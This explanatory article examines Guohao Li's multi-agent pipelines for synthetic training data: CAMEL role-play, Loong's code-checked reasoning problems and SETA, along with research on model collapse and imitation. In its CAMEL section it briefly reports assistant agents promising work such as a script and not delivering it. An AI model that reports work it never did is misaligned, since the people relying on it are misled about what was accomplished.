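# Guohao Li's multi-agent pipelines for synthetic training data: CAMEL, Loong and SETA

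## Who Guohao Li is and why he wants agents to produce training data

Guohao Li is an artificial intelligence researcher who founded the open-source research community CAMEL-AI and the company Eigent.AI. He studied communication engineering in China, then moved to the King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia. There, according to KAUST, he worked on computer vision and deep learning under Bernard Ghanem and received a doctorate in computer science in 2023. He has also been a postdoctoral researcher with Philip Torr at Oxford. Ghanem and Torr now advise CAMEL-AI, and CAMEL-AI's *We are Finding the Scaling Laws of Agents* lists Li as chief executive of both CAMEL-AI and Eigent.AI. According to Eigent AI's *Imagining A Society where Artificial Agents & Humans Coexist*, the company grew out of CAMEL-AI, was founded in 2023 and is based in the United Kingdom.

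Since 2023, Li and his co-authors have used groups of agents to write training data for language models. An agent here is a language model that has a role, instructions and sometimes tools, and acts over several steps. In CAMEL (2023), two agents play a user and an assistant and work through a task in conversation. Loong (2025) uses code to check the answers to synthetic reasoning problems. SETA (2026) produces tasks for an agent to carry out on a computer's command line, each with a test of whether the agent succeeded.

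### The basic terms

One small problem is enough to introduce the vocabulary. A train leaves at 14:50 and the journey takes 95 minutes; when does it arrive?

Instruction tuning is further training of a language model on pairs of instructions and good responses, such as the question "If a journey starts at 14:50 and takes 95 minutes, when does it end?" and the answer "16:25". Either a person or a model can write these pairs, and training examples written by a model are called synthetic data. For example, a model asked to vary this question might change the departure to 22:40 and the journey to 135 minutes, and give the answer 00:55. If a stronger model writes the responses and a weaker one learns from them, the stronger one is called the teacher and the weaker one the student. The teacher often writes out its reasoning too, which is called a chain of thought. Here it might write that 95 minutes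 is an hour and 35 minutes, that an hour after 14:50 is 15:50, and that another 35 minutes makes 16:25. A student that trains on this learns the steps as well as the answer.

Teachers can make mistakes. A teacher that treats the times as decimals will add 0.95 to 14.50 and answer 15:45. A verifier is a program or model that checks whether an answer is correct. For the train problem, a few lines of code are enough. But no short program can tell a good apology to passengers whose train was late from a bad one, so developers often use a second language model to grade responses like that. A model judge is far more flexible than code, but it may share the blind spots of the model it grades.

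Training can also use a verifier directly. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the student might attempt the train problem eight times. Three attempts end in 16:25 and earn a reward of 1, and the other five earn 0. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make the successful attempts more likely. This requires a problem and a way to check the answer, but no worked solution. An environment extends the idea to tasks with many steps. The agent might get a timetable website and a booking form, and at the end a program checks whether the right ticket exists.

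Just before CAMEL, *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) set an important precedent for synthetic instruction data. It started from 175 human-written tasks and had the language model GPT-3 propose more. Each prompt showed GPT-3 eight example tasks, six written by people and two it had generated earlier. Discarding near-duplicates left about 52,000 instructions. Training GPT-3 on this data raised its score on a benchmark of unfamiliar tasks by 33 percentage points. In a sample of 200, a human reviewer found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the generated answers were correct and acceptable.

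### The argument, step by step

Li's case for going further is spread over several documents, only some of which name him as an author. He is the first author of the CAMEL paper and the last of thirteen authors on the SETA post, while CAMEL-AI's mission statements are unsigned.

Li's argument for using agents begins with a shortage of human effort. In *CAMEL*, Li, Hammoud and colleagues observed that chat models rely heavily on people to guide the conversation, which is difficult and takes time. Training data also relies on people, because somebody has to think of the instruction and write the response, and for a hard problem that person must know enough to check it. The train question takes a minute, while a graduate physics problem can take an expert an afternoon.

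The next step in the argument is that agents can produce both the conversations and the checked answers. If one agent plays the user and another the assistant, the conversation needs no human participant, and a verifier can test any answer that has a definite form. Any competent model can produce conversations easily, but checking is easy only where a program can do it, and most of what people ask a chatbot has no answer key. This step is therefore much stronger for the train problem than for the apology.

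CAMEL-AI's *Scaling Environments for Agents* argues that internet data lacks the interactive settings in which an agent could learn to make long-term decisions by trial and error, and that agents trained on static text alone struggle with cause and effect. For example, a web page about repairing a broken server records the commands that worked for the person who wrote it, but not what other commands would have done. An agent learning from its own mistakes needs to see the results of those other commands too.

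The team therefore concludes that environments are the "missing data" for agents, because nobody can scrape them from the internet. It considers reward design equally hard and proposes dedicated verifiers to keep rewards reliable.

An environment is data only in a loose sense. It contains no examples of good behavior; it generates experience when an agent acts in it, and if its check is faulty, it rewards the wrong behavior every time the agent repeats it. CAMEL-AI appealed for contributors to build environments, but if people must write every task and every check, the shortage of human effort returns. The argument works at scale only if agents can write the environments too, a problem that Shen, Rainton and colleagues took up in *SETA*.

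The team cited OpenAI's Operator and Deep Research, xAI's Grok 3 and DeepSeek's R1 as evidence that reinforcement learning suits agents. DeepSeek's work is the strongest example, because R1-Zero developed long chains of thought and self-correction through reinforcement learning alone, without first imitating worked examples. These cases support the claim about learning from rewards, but they offer little support for the claim that groups of agents have an advantage, since each developer trained a single model.

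### The "scaling laws of agents"

Li's interest in groups of agents draws on Marvin Minsky's 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, which explains intelligence as the joint product of many simple processes. Li started from the book in *Building AI Society with Agents*, a set of slides on the CAMEL paper, which NeurIPS accepted in 2023. The slides are on the NeurIPS conference site, and their title page names only Li. In them, Li wrote that the emergence of model abilities "is the past" and that of agent abilities "is the future", and put the question "The next scaling laws?" above a picture of the new multi-agent systems. A smaller part of the slides covers training data, in particular fine-tuning language models with the CAMEL datasets.

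CAMEL-AI later turned the question into a mission. In machine learning a scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to measurements. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models of different sizes and found that the error in predicting text, L, falls with the number of parameters, N, roughly as

L(N) = (N₀ / N)^0.076

where N₀ is a constant, so long as data and computing power do not run short. Ten times as many parameters cut the error by about 16%.

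For agents, the team proposes three dimensions. The first is the number of agents, and what new abilities appear when many interact. The second is environments that are realistic enough to teach complex decisions and that return useful rewards. The third is evolution, in which agents improve through memory and through experience in those environments.

CAMEL-AI illustrates the idea with a three-dimensional surface, under a heading that presents it as the team's hypothesis. The graph is not a measured law. It has no fitted exponent and can't be used to predict how much a tenfold increase in environments would improve an agent. The text also lists evolution as something to scale alongside the other two dimensions, while the graph plots it as the height of the surface, a result of those two. To state a real law, the team would have to decide whether evolution is an input or a result, and define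 how to measure it.

The team gives mostly general reasons for favoring multi-agent systems. CAMEL-AI (2024) mentions diversity, the division of large problems into small ones, the example of human society, the scattering of real-world information, and the ease of spreading computation across agents. The team also believes that artificial general intelligence, if it exists, must be a multi-agent system. None of this shows that several agents write better training data than one model with a good prompt. Testing that narrower claim requires comparing the two directly.

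### From prompts to environments

In the October 2024 version of the post, the third dimension was memory, and the example was software that organizes knowledge into graphs for agents to consult. The later version replaces memory with evolution and adds that the team is building reinforcement learning environments.

In 2023, the CAMEL agents relied almost entirely on carefully written prompts that assigned them roles and kept them cooperating on a task. By 2025, the CAMEL-AI team had become critical of this approach, and role-based prompts came first in its list of prompt-engineering techniques with serious limitations. The team granted that such prompts work for prototypes, but said the resulting agents often fail in unforeseen situations. It also said that prompts can introduce biases and invented outputs, and that writing good ones for complex tasks takes expertise and a lot of trial and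 error. It called for a move to end-to-end reinforcement learning, in which an agent trains on whole tasks.

This criticism applies to CAMEL's own founding technique, but less than it first appears to, because a prompt too brittle to run a dependable agent may still produce usable training examples if something removes the bad ones. The team kept generating data and added checks. CAMEL-AI's launch page for *Scaling Environments for Agents*, from the week of the community's second birthday, has the slogan "The future of agents is data-driven" and presents Loong, with its verifiers, on the second day. CAMEL-AI's *We are Building A HuggingFace-like Community for Multi-agent systems* now places the three projects in different parts of the scheme: CAMEL under the number of agents, Loong under environments, and SETA split between environments and evolution.

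The idea also reached the wider research community. The NeurIPS 2025 *Workshop on Scaling Environments for Agents (SEA)* described environments as the essential "data" for agents and compared scaling them to scaling models and datasets. This is weak evidence of independent agreement because Ghanem and Torr were among the organizers, although Li was not (Yu, 2025).

### Model collapse

The main general objection to synthetic data is that a model trained on another model's output will inherit its errors and lose variety. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues named this effect model collapse in 2023, and their 2024 *Nature* paper, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, is the best-known demonstration. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a replacement for the training set, trained the next model on the replacement, and repeated the process.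 By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with different-colored tails.

Rare material disappears first, partly because of ordinary sampling. Suppose one training example in a thousand is about a train that arrives after midnight, and each new training set consists of a thousand random examples from the previous model. The chance that none of them is about such a train is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. A model trained without any such examples will rarely if ever produce one, so the next generation has almost no way to recover the case.

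That experiment discarded most or all of the real data at each step, and the damage was much smaller when the researchers kept a tenth of the original text. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, then compared replacing the old data with adding to it. For linear regression, they proved that replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. If the new data are added instead, the error never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times that of the first model. Noise from generation i is diluted in a pool i times as large, so its contribution to the error shrinks as 1/i², and the sum of those terms is finite.

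Filtering synthetic data is the other standard reply. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained models to compute matrix eigenvalues and summarize news. Unfiltered synthetic data degraded performance on both tasks, but selecting examples with a verifier, even an imperfect one, could prevent this.

Later work supports both replies, with some conditions. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than a thousand language models on different data mixtures. With large amounts of data, models trained on one part rephrased web text to two parts natural text reached the same error five to ten times faster than models trained on natural text alone. Synthetic textbooks on their own did worse than natural text in many areas. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data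 Verification* that filtering synthetic data with a verifier improves a model at first, but over many rounds the model drifts toward the knowledge built into the verifier. Unless the verifier is perfectly reliable, the gains level off and may reverse.

Li's pipelines do not repeatedly train a model on its own output over many generations, so they probably won't fail the way the jackrabbit example did. A more immediate danger is that, in a single step, a student model copies its teacher's errors or a faulty check lets them through. RLVR reduces the copying because the reward comes from outside the model, but it may also make the model's solutions less varied. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. The trained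 models scored higher when k was 1, but the original models scored higher when k was large, which suggests that training had concentrated the models on solutions they could already find. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained for longer on a more varied set of tasks, and their model solved some problems that the original model had failed in every attempt.

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) also addresses variety. It agrees that agents need more environments, but argues that adding tasks under fixed rules leaves agents brittle when the rules change, and that developers should vary the rules. As a position paper, it does not settle the matter, but if it is right, a thousand agent-written tasks on one kind of machine may offer much less variety than one would expect from so many tasks.

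## Case 1: the CAMEL role-play datasets of 2023

CAMEL, the first of Li's three projects, turns conversations between a user agent and an assistant agent into training data, a method the team named role-playing. The team also published large sets of math and science problems, which a single model wrote and solved without any conversation. The best-documented later uses of CAMEL's data involve these problems, so they provide limited evidence about groups of agents.

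### Role-playing, step by step

In Li and colleagues' example, a person supplies the rough idea of a stock-trading bot and picks the roles of stock trader for the user and Python programmer for the assistant. The person doesn't need to know how to build the bot.

A third agent, the task specifier, makes the idea concrete. Here it proposes a bot that monitors social media for positive and negative comments about a particular stock and trades on the results. The team added this step because agents usually need a specific task, which is hard for someone outside the field to write.

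The trader and the programmer are both copies of gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI chat model. Before the conversation starts, each receives a system prompt, a standing set of instructions. The two prompts are nearly symmetrical. Both state the task and the roles and forbid the agents to swap roles. The trader must give one instruction at a time and send a fixed marker when the task is complete. The programmer must answer each instruction with a specific solution, decline honestly if it cannot comply, and end with the words "Next request" so that the conversation continues. The team calls this inception prompting because people write prompts only at the beginning, and the agents then prompt each other.

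From there the conversation is a loop. If I is an instruction and S a solution, the history after step t is

M_t = {(I₀, S₀), …, (I_t, S_t)}

The user agent U reads the history and writes the next instruction. The assistant agent A reads the history and that instruction, and writes a solution:

I_{t+1} = U(M_t)

S_{t+1} = A(M_t, I_{t+1})

The new pair is then added to the history. In the trading-bot conversation, the trader first asks the programmer to install software libraries, then to import them, then to set up access to Twitter. In the fourteenth and last instruction, the trader asks for a function that watches social media and trades continuously. After the programmer supplies it, the trader sends the end marker.

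The prompts also set the format of every message. The trader writes "Instruction:" and "Input:", and the programmer's reply begins with "Solution:". For the Twitter step, the instruction is to set up the login, the input is a list of access keys, and the solution is a few lines of code. Instruction-tuning datasets typically use the same three parts, so a short script can split this conversation into 14 training examples.

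The end marker records only the user agent's judgment that the task is done, and nobody ran the code. In the published conversation, the programmer gives the same name to two functions, one for deciding on a trade and one for placing the order. In Python the later definition replaces the earlier one, so pasting the pieces together in order would produce a program that crashes when it first tries to decide on a trade. Most of the 14 answers look reasonable separately, so they may still be usable as training examples, but the conversation as a whole did not accomplish its task.

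### Scaling up to 25,000 conversations

For the AI Society dataset, the team also used a model instead of a human to come up with the ideas. The model listed 50 assistant roles, 50 user roles and 10 tasks for each pair, which gives 50 × 50 × 10 = 25,000 conversations. In one, a doctor helps an artist draw medical illustrations of the digestive system. The Code dataset works the same way, with programmers in 20 programming languages helping people in 50 fields, from accounting to urban planning.

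This is an easy way to get variety, though the grid is less varied than its size suggests. Both lists of roles contain a developer, a programmer, a web developer and either a software developer or a software engineer. Pairing these four roles from each list produces 160 conversations in which one programmer helps another.

Li and colleagues found four recurring failures. Sometimes the agents swapped roles and the assistant began giving instructions. Sometimes the assistant repeated an instruction instead of carrying it out. It also sometimes said it would do something, such as write a script, and then didn't do it. Some conversations never ended because the agents kept thanking each other and saying goodbye. In one of these, the goodbyes continued even after the assistant remarked that they seemed to be stuck in a loop.

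The team therefore added stopping rules. A conversation ends when the user agent sends the end marker or gives no instruction for three rounds, when the assistant gives an instruction, when either agent reaches the model's limit on text length, or after 40 messages. The 40-message limit controls cost, which grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length because the agents reread the whole history at each step.

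In AI Society, conversations stopped most often because the assistant had swapped roles and given an instruction. Most Code conversations reached the length limit. The team tried removing the fixed format for the assistant's answers and adding a planner that split each task into subtasks beforehand. With either change, more conversations reached the end marker, but the assistant also made more empty promises.

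A conversation that breaks down halfway can still yield good examples from its first half. The more serious limitation is that the stopping rules check only form, so they can catch an assistant that starts giving orders but not one that confidently gives a wrong answer.

### The math and science problems

The team generated the Math and Science datasets with GPT-4, a stronger model than gpt-3.5-turbo, without any conversation between agents. For Math, GPT-4 listed 25 topics and 25 subtopics for each, then wrote and solved 80 problems per subtopic, for a total of 50,000. Science used the same method with 32 problems per subtopic, which gave 20,000 problems each in physics, chemistry and biology. The solution prompt tells GPT-4 to act as a physicist, for example, but GPT-4 answers each problem only once. CAMEL's project page offers AI Society and Code in both chat and instruction formats, and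 Math and Science in chat format only.

GPT-4 wrote both the problems and the solutions, and the recipe has no step for checking them. One physics example that the team chose to publish asks for the work done on a gas as it shrinks from 6 liters to 2 at constant pressure. The solution correctly calculates about 1,013 joules but calls the process isochoric, which means constant volume. A student model that trains on this example learns the wrong term along with the correct calculation.

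The team warned that its data may contain false information, and that judging such a wide range of tasks would take many experts. Although agents had replaced people in writing the data, there was still a shortage of people to check it. The license allows only non-commercial use of the datasets, and the team advised using models trained on them only for research. Another dataset, Misalignment, simulates malicious uses of agents in order to illustrate the risks of autonomous systems that are not aligned with human intentions.

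### Training LLaMA on the data

To test the datasets, Li and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B, a small language model from Meta, on AI Society, then added Code, Math and Science in turn. At each stage, GPT-4, as judge, compared the new model's answers with the previous model's. The test used 20 questions each for AI Society, code and math, and 60 for science. Each cell below gives the new model's wins, then the previous model's wins, with draws in brackets.

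| Dataset added | AI Society questions | Code questions | Math questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Society | 14–6 | 20–0 | 6–5 (9) | 47–13 |
| Code | 8–8 (4) | 10–9 (1) | 7–8 (5) | 40–19 (1) |
| Math | 9–6 (5) | 10–9 (1) | 16–3 (1) | 49–8 (3) |
| Science | 16–1 (3) | 11–8 (1) | 5–5 (10) | 49–2 (9) |

The final model also beat the original LLaMA-7B on all 120 questions. The team described these results as the emergence of knowledge and wrote that each new dataset improved the model in that dataset's domain. That is clearly true of Math and Science, but adding Code produced a score of 10–9 on code questions, which is no better than chance.

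Some of the largest gains came in domains other than the one just trained on. The model improved greatly on science after training on Code, and again after training on Math, before it had seen any of the science problems. The team attributes the first gain to Code's tasks from scientific fields, but this explains the second gain less well. Another possibility is that Math introduced the first answers written by GPT-4, and the model picked up a style that GPT-4 then favored as judge.

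The CAMEL-trained model's win in every comparison with the original LLaMA-7B is also weaker evidence than it looks. LLaMA-7B had learned to continue text and had no training in answering questions. When asked for the slope of a line through two points, it restated the question as the start of a sentence and stopped, while the CAMEL-trained model worked out the correct answer, 1. Almost any set of instructions and responses would teach a model to attempt an answer, so the comparison is little evidence of what the CAMEL data in particular contributed.

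HumanEval, a collection of short programming problems, is a better test because each program either passes its automatic checks or fails. Training on all four datasets raised LLaMA-7B's pass@1 score, which allows one attempt per problem, from 10.5% to 14.0%, and its pass@100 score, which allows a hundred, from 36.5% to 57.9%. Vicuna-7B, another chat model built on LLaMA, scored 11.0% and 42.9%. CAMEL's model also beat Vicuna-7B on HumanEval+, which has stricter checks, by 12.2% to 9.9% on pass@1 and 50.0% to 34.7% on pass@100.

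The trained model could find a correct program for many more problems, but seldom on the first attempt. That helps if a verifier can pick the correct program out of a hundred, but it helps much less if a user wants one answer. For comparison, gpt-3.5-turbo solved 69.4% of the problems on the first attempt.

These tests support the claim that training on the combined data improved LLaMA-7B's programming ability. They cannot show that role-playing caused the improvement, because the final model's training data also included the 110,000 problems that GPT-4 wrote and solved by itself. The team also did not train a control model on the same number of examples from another source, such as instructions and answers that gpt-3.5-turbo wrote without a partner, as in Self-Instruct.

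In a separate evaluation, people preferred a GPT-4 summary of the agents' conversation to a single answer from gpt-3.5-turbo in 76.3% of responses. This measures how well the agents solve tasks, not how useful their conversations are as training data.

### What other developers did with the data

Other developers soon used the datasets. In *OpenHermes-7B*, teknium writes that the model's training data consisted of 242,000 examples, most of them written by GPT-4, from several open collections, including CAMEL's "domain expert" datasets. An earlier model, Nous-Hermes, used the same mixture plus two private datasets. Yue, Qu and colleagues also included CAMEL's math problems in MathInstruct, a collection of about 260,000 examples that they assembled to train the mathematics models in *MAmmoTH* (2023).

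A quotation on the CAMEL-AI home page, credited to Databricks, puts CAMEL data at 19.54% of the training data for the chat model MPT-30B-Chat. Another testimonial there, from the open-source project Valory, is less reliable. Valory describes the "Domain Expert" dataset as 25,000 conversations between two GPT-3.5 agents, and says that both OpenHermes and "the Microsoft Phi model" were trained on it. But 25,000 is the figure for AI Society, and the name "Domain Expert" fits the math and science problems much better. Teknium's statement that most of the OpenHermes data came from GPT-4 also fits those problems better.

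The claim about Phi appears to be wrong. Microsoft's 2023 report on Phi-1.5 describes training on filtered code and synthetic textbook-style text, and does not list CAMEL data. The confusion may have arisen because the developer of OpenHermes also released Phi-Hermes, a version of Phi-1.5 further trained on the Hermes data.

Inclusion in a training mixture is evidence that developers found the data convenient and worth having. It doesn't show how much the data helped, because when a model trains on six collections at once, any of them could account for its scores.

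Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, ran the kind of controlled comparison that was missing. They wanted to find the best questions for teaching a model to reason, and considered 14 sources in science alone. They gave CAMEL's chemistry problems as one example of fully synthetic questions. They took 31,600 questions from each source and had DeepSeek-R1, a much newer reasoning model, write new answers even where answers already existed. They then trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on each set and measured the results.

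The weakest source of science questions gave an average of 21.1% on science benchmarks, compared with 45.3% for questions that a model had extracted from organic chemistry textbooks. The researchers chose the textbook questions for their final dataset, along with physics questions from the forum StackExchange, and left out CAMEL's. In mathematics, a set of model-written questions gave 58.8% and the best human-written set gave 58.5%, so the researchers did not find that human questions were better in general.

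Mixing 16 sources of code questions gave results about five percentage points worse, on average, than using the best two. Breadth of sources therefore doesn't make up for weaker questions, although CAMEL has a different kind of breadth, since its grid of roles spreads a single source over many subjects.

Guha and colleagues also tried many ways of filtering out bad answers, and none worked significantly better than keeping every answer. This makes CAMEL's lack of checking look less damaging than one might expect, at least for data that a student model imitates. But the answers in this experiment came from far stronger teachers than gpt-3.5-turbo, and a weaker teacher's mistakes could do more harm.

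### Does the student learn more than a style?

The main objection to this kind of data is that a student model copies its teacher's writing style without gaining much of its ability. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues argued this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained models of various sizes on ChatGPT's outputs, and human raters judged the resulting models competitive with ChatGPT. But more targeted tests showed that the students closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the training data did not cover well.

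CAMEL's comparisons with a model judge are open to this objection. Asked how the body regulates its temperature, the original LLaMA-7B gave a short answer and the trained model gave a long one with numbered points. GPT-4 scored them 8 and 10 and praised the second for being comprehensive and well organized, even though the first wrongly listed panting as a way humans cool down. The HumanEval result is harder to dismiss, because a polished style does not help a program pass its tests. It also fits the 2023 finding, since the CAMEL data contained a lot of code.

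Later work has shown that imitation can transfer a great deal of ability when the examples include the teacher's reasoning. Guha and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, OpenThinker3-7B, on 1.2 million examples from the teacher model QwQ-32B, without any reinforcement learning. It scored 53% on AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition, and 54% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Both tests have definite answers, so copying the teacher's style alone would not raise the score.

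A student model can even outperform its teacher on a narrow task. In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model learned to classify Supreme Court opinions as conservative, liberal or neither. DeepSeek-R1 labeled each training example five times, and the researchers kept only the responses that agreed with the majority. The student's accuracy rose from 27.1% to 81.9%, compared with 73.9% for DeepSeek-R1. The vote probably removed many of the teacher's less consistent mistakes, so the student learned from better answers than the teacher usually gives.

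A weaker model can be a better teacher. DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than QwQ-32B on average, but students trained on QwQ-32B's outputs outperformed those trained on DeepSeek-R1's by 1.9 percentage points with code data and 2.6 with math data.

Imitation still has drawbacks. OpenThinker3-7B, whose training data included nothing about safety, gave fully harmful responses to 55.5% of harmful requests, up from 14.5% for the model it was trained from. The student models' reasoning can also be brittle. OpenThinker-32B, a larger model from the same project, went from almost always right to almost always wrong on simple puzzles when details such as the numbers changed. Imitation cannot be the whole explanation, because QwQ-32B, which had also gone through reinforcement learning, fluctuated just as much. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini were much steadier.

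## Case 2: Loong and reasoning problems checked by running code

After CAMEL, CAMEL-AI added several data tools to its open-source library. CAMEL-AI's *Datagen* documentation describes a chain-of-thought generator that compares each attempt with a known answer and, if the attempt fails, finds the faulty step and tries again from there. Source2Synth turns a document into questions that require combining several facts from it. In a self-improvement tool, one agent writes a solution, a second agent or a scoring model criticizes it, and the first agent revises it, for up to three rounds by default. The team also used the library for distillation, which means collecting a teacher model's reasoning to train a student model. CAMEL-AI's *Distill Math Reasoning Data from DeepSeek R1 with CAMEL* reports that the team published solutions to about 4,000 competition problems and 7,000 grade-school problems,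 taken from existing collections.

Loong, which the team announced in April 2025, is for questions that nobody has answered yet. A model can write thousands of new physics problems, but they come without trusted answers for RLVR to check against. CAMEL-AI's *Loong* (2025) explains that providing trusted answers for all of them would take human supervision, which costs too much. The CAMEL math and science problems also lacked trusted answers, and the team did not add them. In Loong, a model writes a program to solve each problem, and the program's output serves as the answer. The team hypothesizes that a model that can run code solves problems much more reliably than one that only reasons in words.

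Huang, Rishabh and colleagues (2025) later published the full description in *Loong*, in September 2025. Li is the last of the paper's 46 authors and its corresponding author. The project has two parts: LoongBench, a collection of problems with known answers, and LoongEnv, which generates new problems from them.

### LoongBench: the seed problems

LoongBench is a seed dataset, a small checked set of examples from which a pipeline generates new ones. Huang and colleagues report 8,729 problems in 12 domains, from chemistry to blackjack, but the domain counts in CAMEL-AI's *Loong* repository add up to 9,653. Each problem has a question, an answer and Python code that should produce the answer.

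The medical problems show how the filtering works. They come from MedCalc-Bench, a benchmark of calculations based on notes about a patient, such as an estimate of kidney function. The team took up to 30 problems for each type of calculation, 1,192 in total. GPT-4.1 then wrote code to solve each one, using a library of medical formulas. The code failed to run for 75 problems, which left 1,117. A text-matching script compared the code's output with the benchmark's answer and rejected another 201, which left 916.

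The filter does not show why those 201 failed. GPT-4.1 may have picked the wrong formula, the benchmark's answer may be wrong, or the script may have missed a match because of formatting. The surviving answers are more trustworthy because two sources agree on them, but the filter also removes problems that GPT-4.1 could not solve. The math domain has the same bias. The team kept only problems for which OpenAI's o3-mini wrote correct code, so o3-mini's later score of 97.4% on them, the highest of the six models tested, is less impressive.

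The medical data also offer some support for the hypothesis about code. GPT-4.1 with code and the formula library matched the benchmark's answer on 77% of the original 1,192 problems. Without tools, none of the six models correctly answered more than 59.6% of the 916 problems kept from that set. This comparison is rough, because GPT-4.1 was not among the six, and the library gave it formulas that they had to recall.

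The team calls LoongBench "human-vetted", but for much of the collection, people vetted at most the source. The label is accurate for graph theory, where people checked all 178 problems by hand, and for security, where they reviewed every entry. The medicine and math problems came from established benchmarks, but models and scripts decided which ones to keep. In chemistry, by far the largest domain with 3,076 problems, o3-mini rewrote unclear questions from an existing dataset, and Huang and colleagues describe no check on the rewritten versions. In programming, DeepSeek-R1 decided whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet's solutions were correct.

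Scores on LoongBench vary widely by domain. The best model solved every programming problem but only 13.2% of the mathematical programming problems, which involve finding the best solution under constraints. Huang and colleagues describe this spread as a well-calibrated range of difficulty. But the low score is partly due to a limit of 4,096 tokens (word fragments) per response, which cut off some answers.

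### LoongEnv: from a seed to a reward

One of the graph theory seeds is a question about whether four points joined in a ring form a 3-regular graph, meaning that every point has exactly three connections. They don't, because each point has two. A question agent might add the two diagonals and ask again. A coding agent then writes a short program to answer the new question, and LoongEnv runs it and returns "True".

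The model being trained reasons in words, without seeing the program's output, that each point now has three connections, so the answer is yes. A verifier compares the two answers by meaning, so "yes" matches "True", and the model receives a reward only if they match. The verifier is currently a model judge, which the team hopes to replace with more reliable programs for each domain.

The question agent can use three strategies. In few-shot prompting, it is given a few seed problems with their answers and writes new ones in a similar style. Self-Instruct, adapted from the 2022 method, is meant to produce more varied questions. Evol-Instruct changes an existing question step by step, usually to make it harder. For example, it might take a problem about a train that leaves at 14:50 and takes 95 minutes, and add a change of trains, then a time zone.

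### Does agreement make an answer correct?

The team expected many of the programs to give wrong answers and relied on comparing them with answers reached by reasoning to filter out the errors. CAMEL-AI argues that when the two match, the answer is "highly likely" to be correct because the methods are so different. The team did not measure how often matching answers are correct, but a simple calculation shows what this depends on.

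Suppose the code is right with probability p, the reasoning is right with probability q, and their errors are independent. Both are right with probability pq, and in that case they agree. Both are wrong with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). They then agree only if they arrive at the same wrong answer, which happens with probability c. The chance that an agreed answer is correct is therefore

pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)c)

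The numbers in this table are illustrative, not measurements.

| Type of question | p | q | c | Agreed answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 98% |
| Easy, yes or no | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 | 86% |
| Hard | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 52% |
| Hard, with a tempting mistake | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 18% |

The team's claim holds for the first row and fails badly for the last. In a batch with equal numbers of questions from those two rows, 65% of the agreed answers would be correct, and 97% of the incorrect ones would be on the hard questions, which a student has the most to learn from.

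Wrong programs also do harm when their answers differ from the student's. On the hard questions in the table, the code is wrong 70% of the time, so a student that reasons correctly would usually get no reward.

For yes-or-no questions like the one about the graph, c is always 1, because there is only one wrong answer. For numerical questions, wrong answers often match when they come from a misunderstanding, but rarely when they come from careless slips. Suppose a car drives somewhere at 60 kilometers per hour and returns at 40. Its average speed for the whole trip is 48, because it spends longer on the slower leg, but an easy mistake is to answer 50. A model that makes this mistake in words can just as easily write a program that averages 60 and 40, which will run without errors and output 50.

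Two agents built on the same model are especially likely to share such mistakes, so their errors are not independent and c is higher. Training could make this worse by teaching the student the coding agent's habitual errors.

Even different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on a set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On a second set, with 349 models and more answer options, the figures were 42% and 13%. The overlap was greater between models from the same company and between more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

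How often two models make the same mistake depends heavily on which models they are, though. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared pairs of models on hard science questions. When at least one model was wrong, both gave the same wrong answer between 2% and 47% of the time, depending on the pair. The questions were also multiple-choice, and problems with open-ended numerical answers leave more room for mistakes to differ.

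*X-Coder* (2026) is a closer parallel to Loong. It generates programming tasks with solutions and tests, and checks both automatically. In a human audit of 150 tasks, 87.3% had a correct reference solution. That is good enough for many kinds of training but well below 98%.

### What the experiments measured

To test LoongEnv, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write 100 questions for each domain and strategy, along with code to answer them. They ran the code, and DeepSeek-R1 then judged whether each question made sense and whether the code solved it. This tests whether a judge approves of the code, not whether the code's answer agrees with that of a separate chain of thought. The team could have tested the agreement rule on the seed problems, since it already had their answers, although it had chosen many of those problems because a model's code could solve them.

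In logic, 92.6% of the few-shot questions passed both checks. DeepSeek-R1 rejected 44.8% of the Self-Instruct questions, and 55.0% of the Evol-Instruct programs did not run. (With exactly 100 questions, every percentage would be a whole number, so the actual counts must have varied.)

For physics, the team also measured how well two models answered the questions.

| Source of physics questions | Passed both checks | GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy | DeepSeek-R1's accuracy |
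|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot | 93.9% | 92.0% | 93.2% |
| Self-Instruct | 82.0% | 83.0% | 87.4% |
| Evol-Instruct | 56.2% | 62.0% | 70.3% |
| Seed problems | – | 71.8% | 77.4% |

Few-shot prompting was the most reliable strategy, but its questions were much easier than the seeds. Only Evol-Instruct's questions had lower scores than the seeds, which Huang and colleagues interpret as evidence that these questions are harder.

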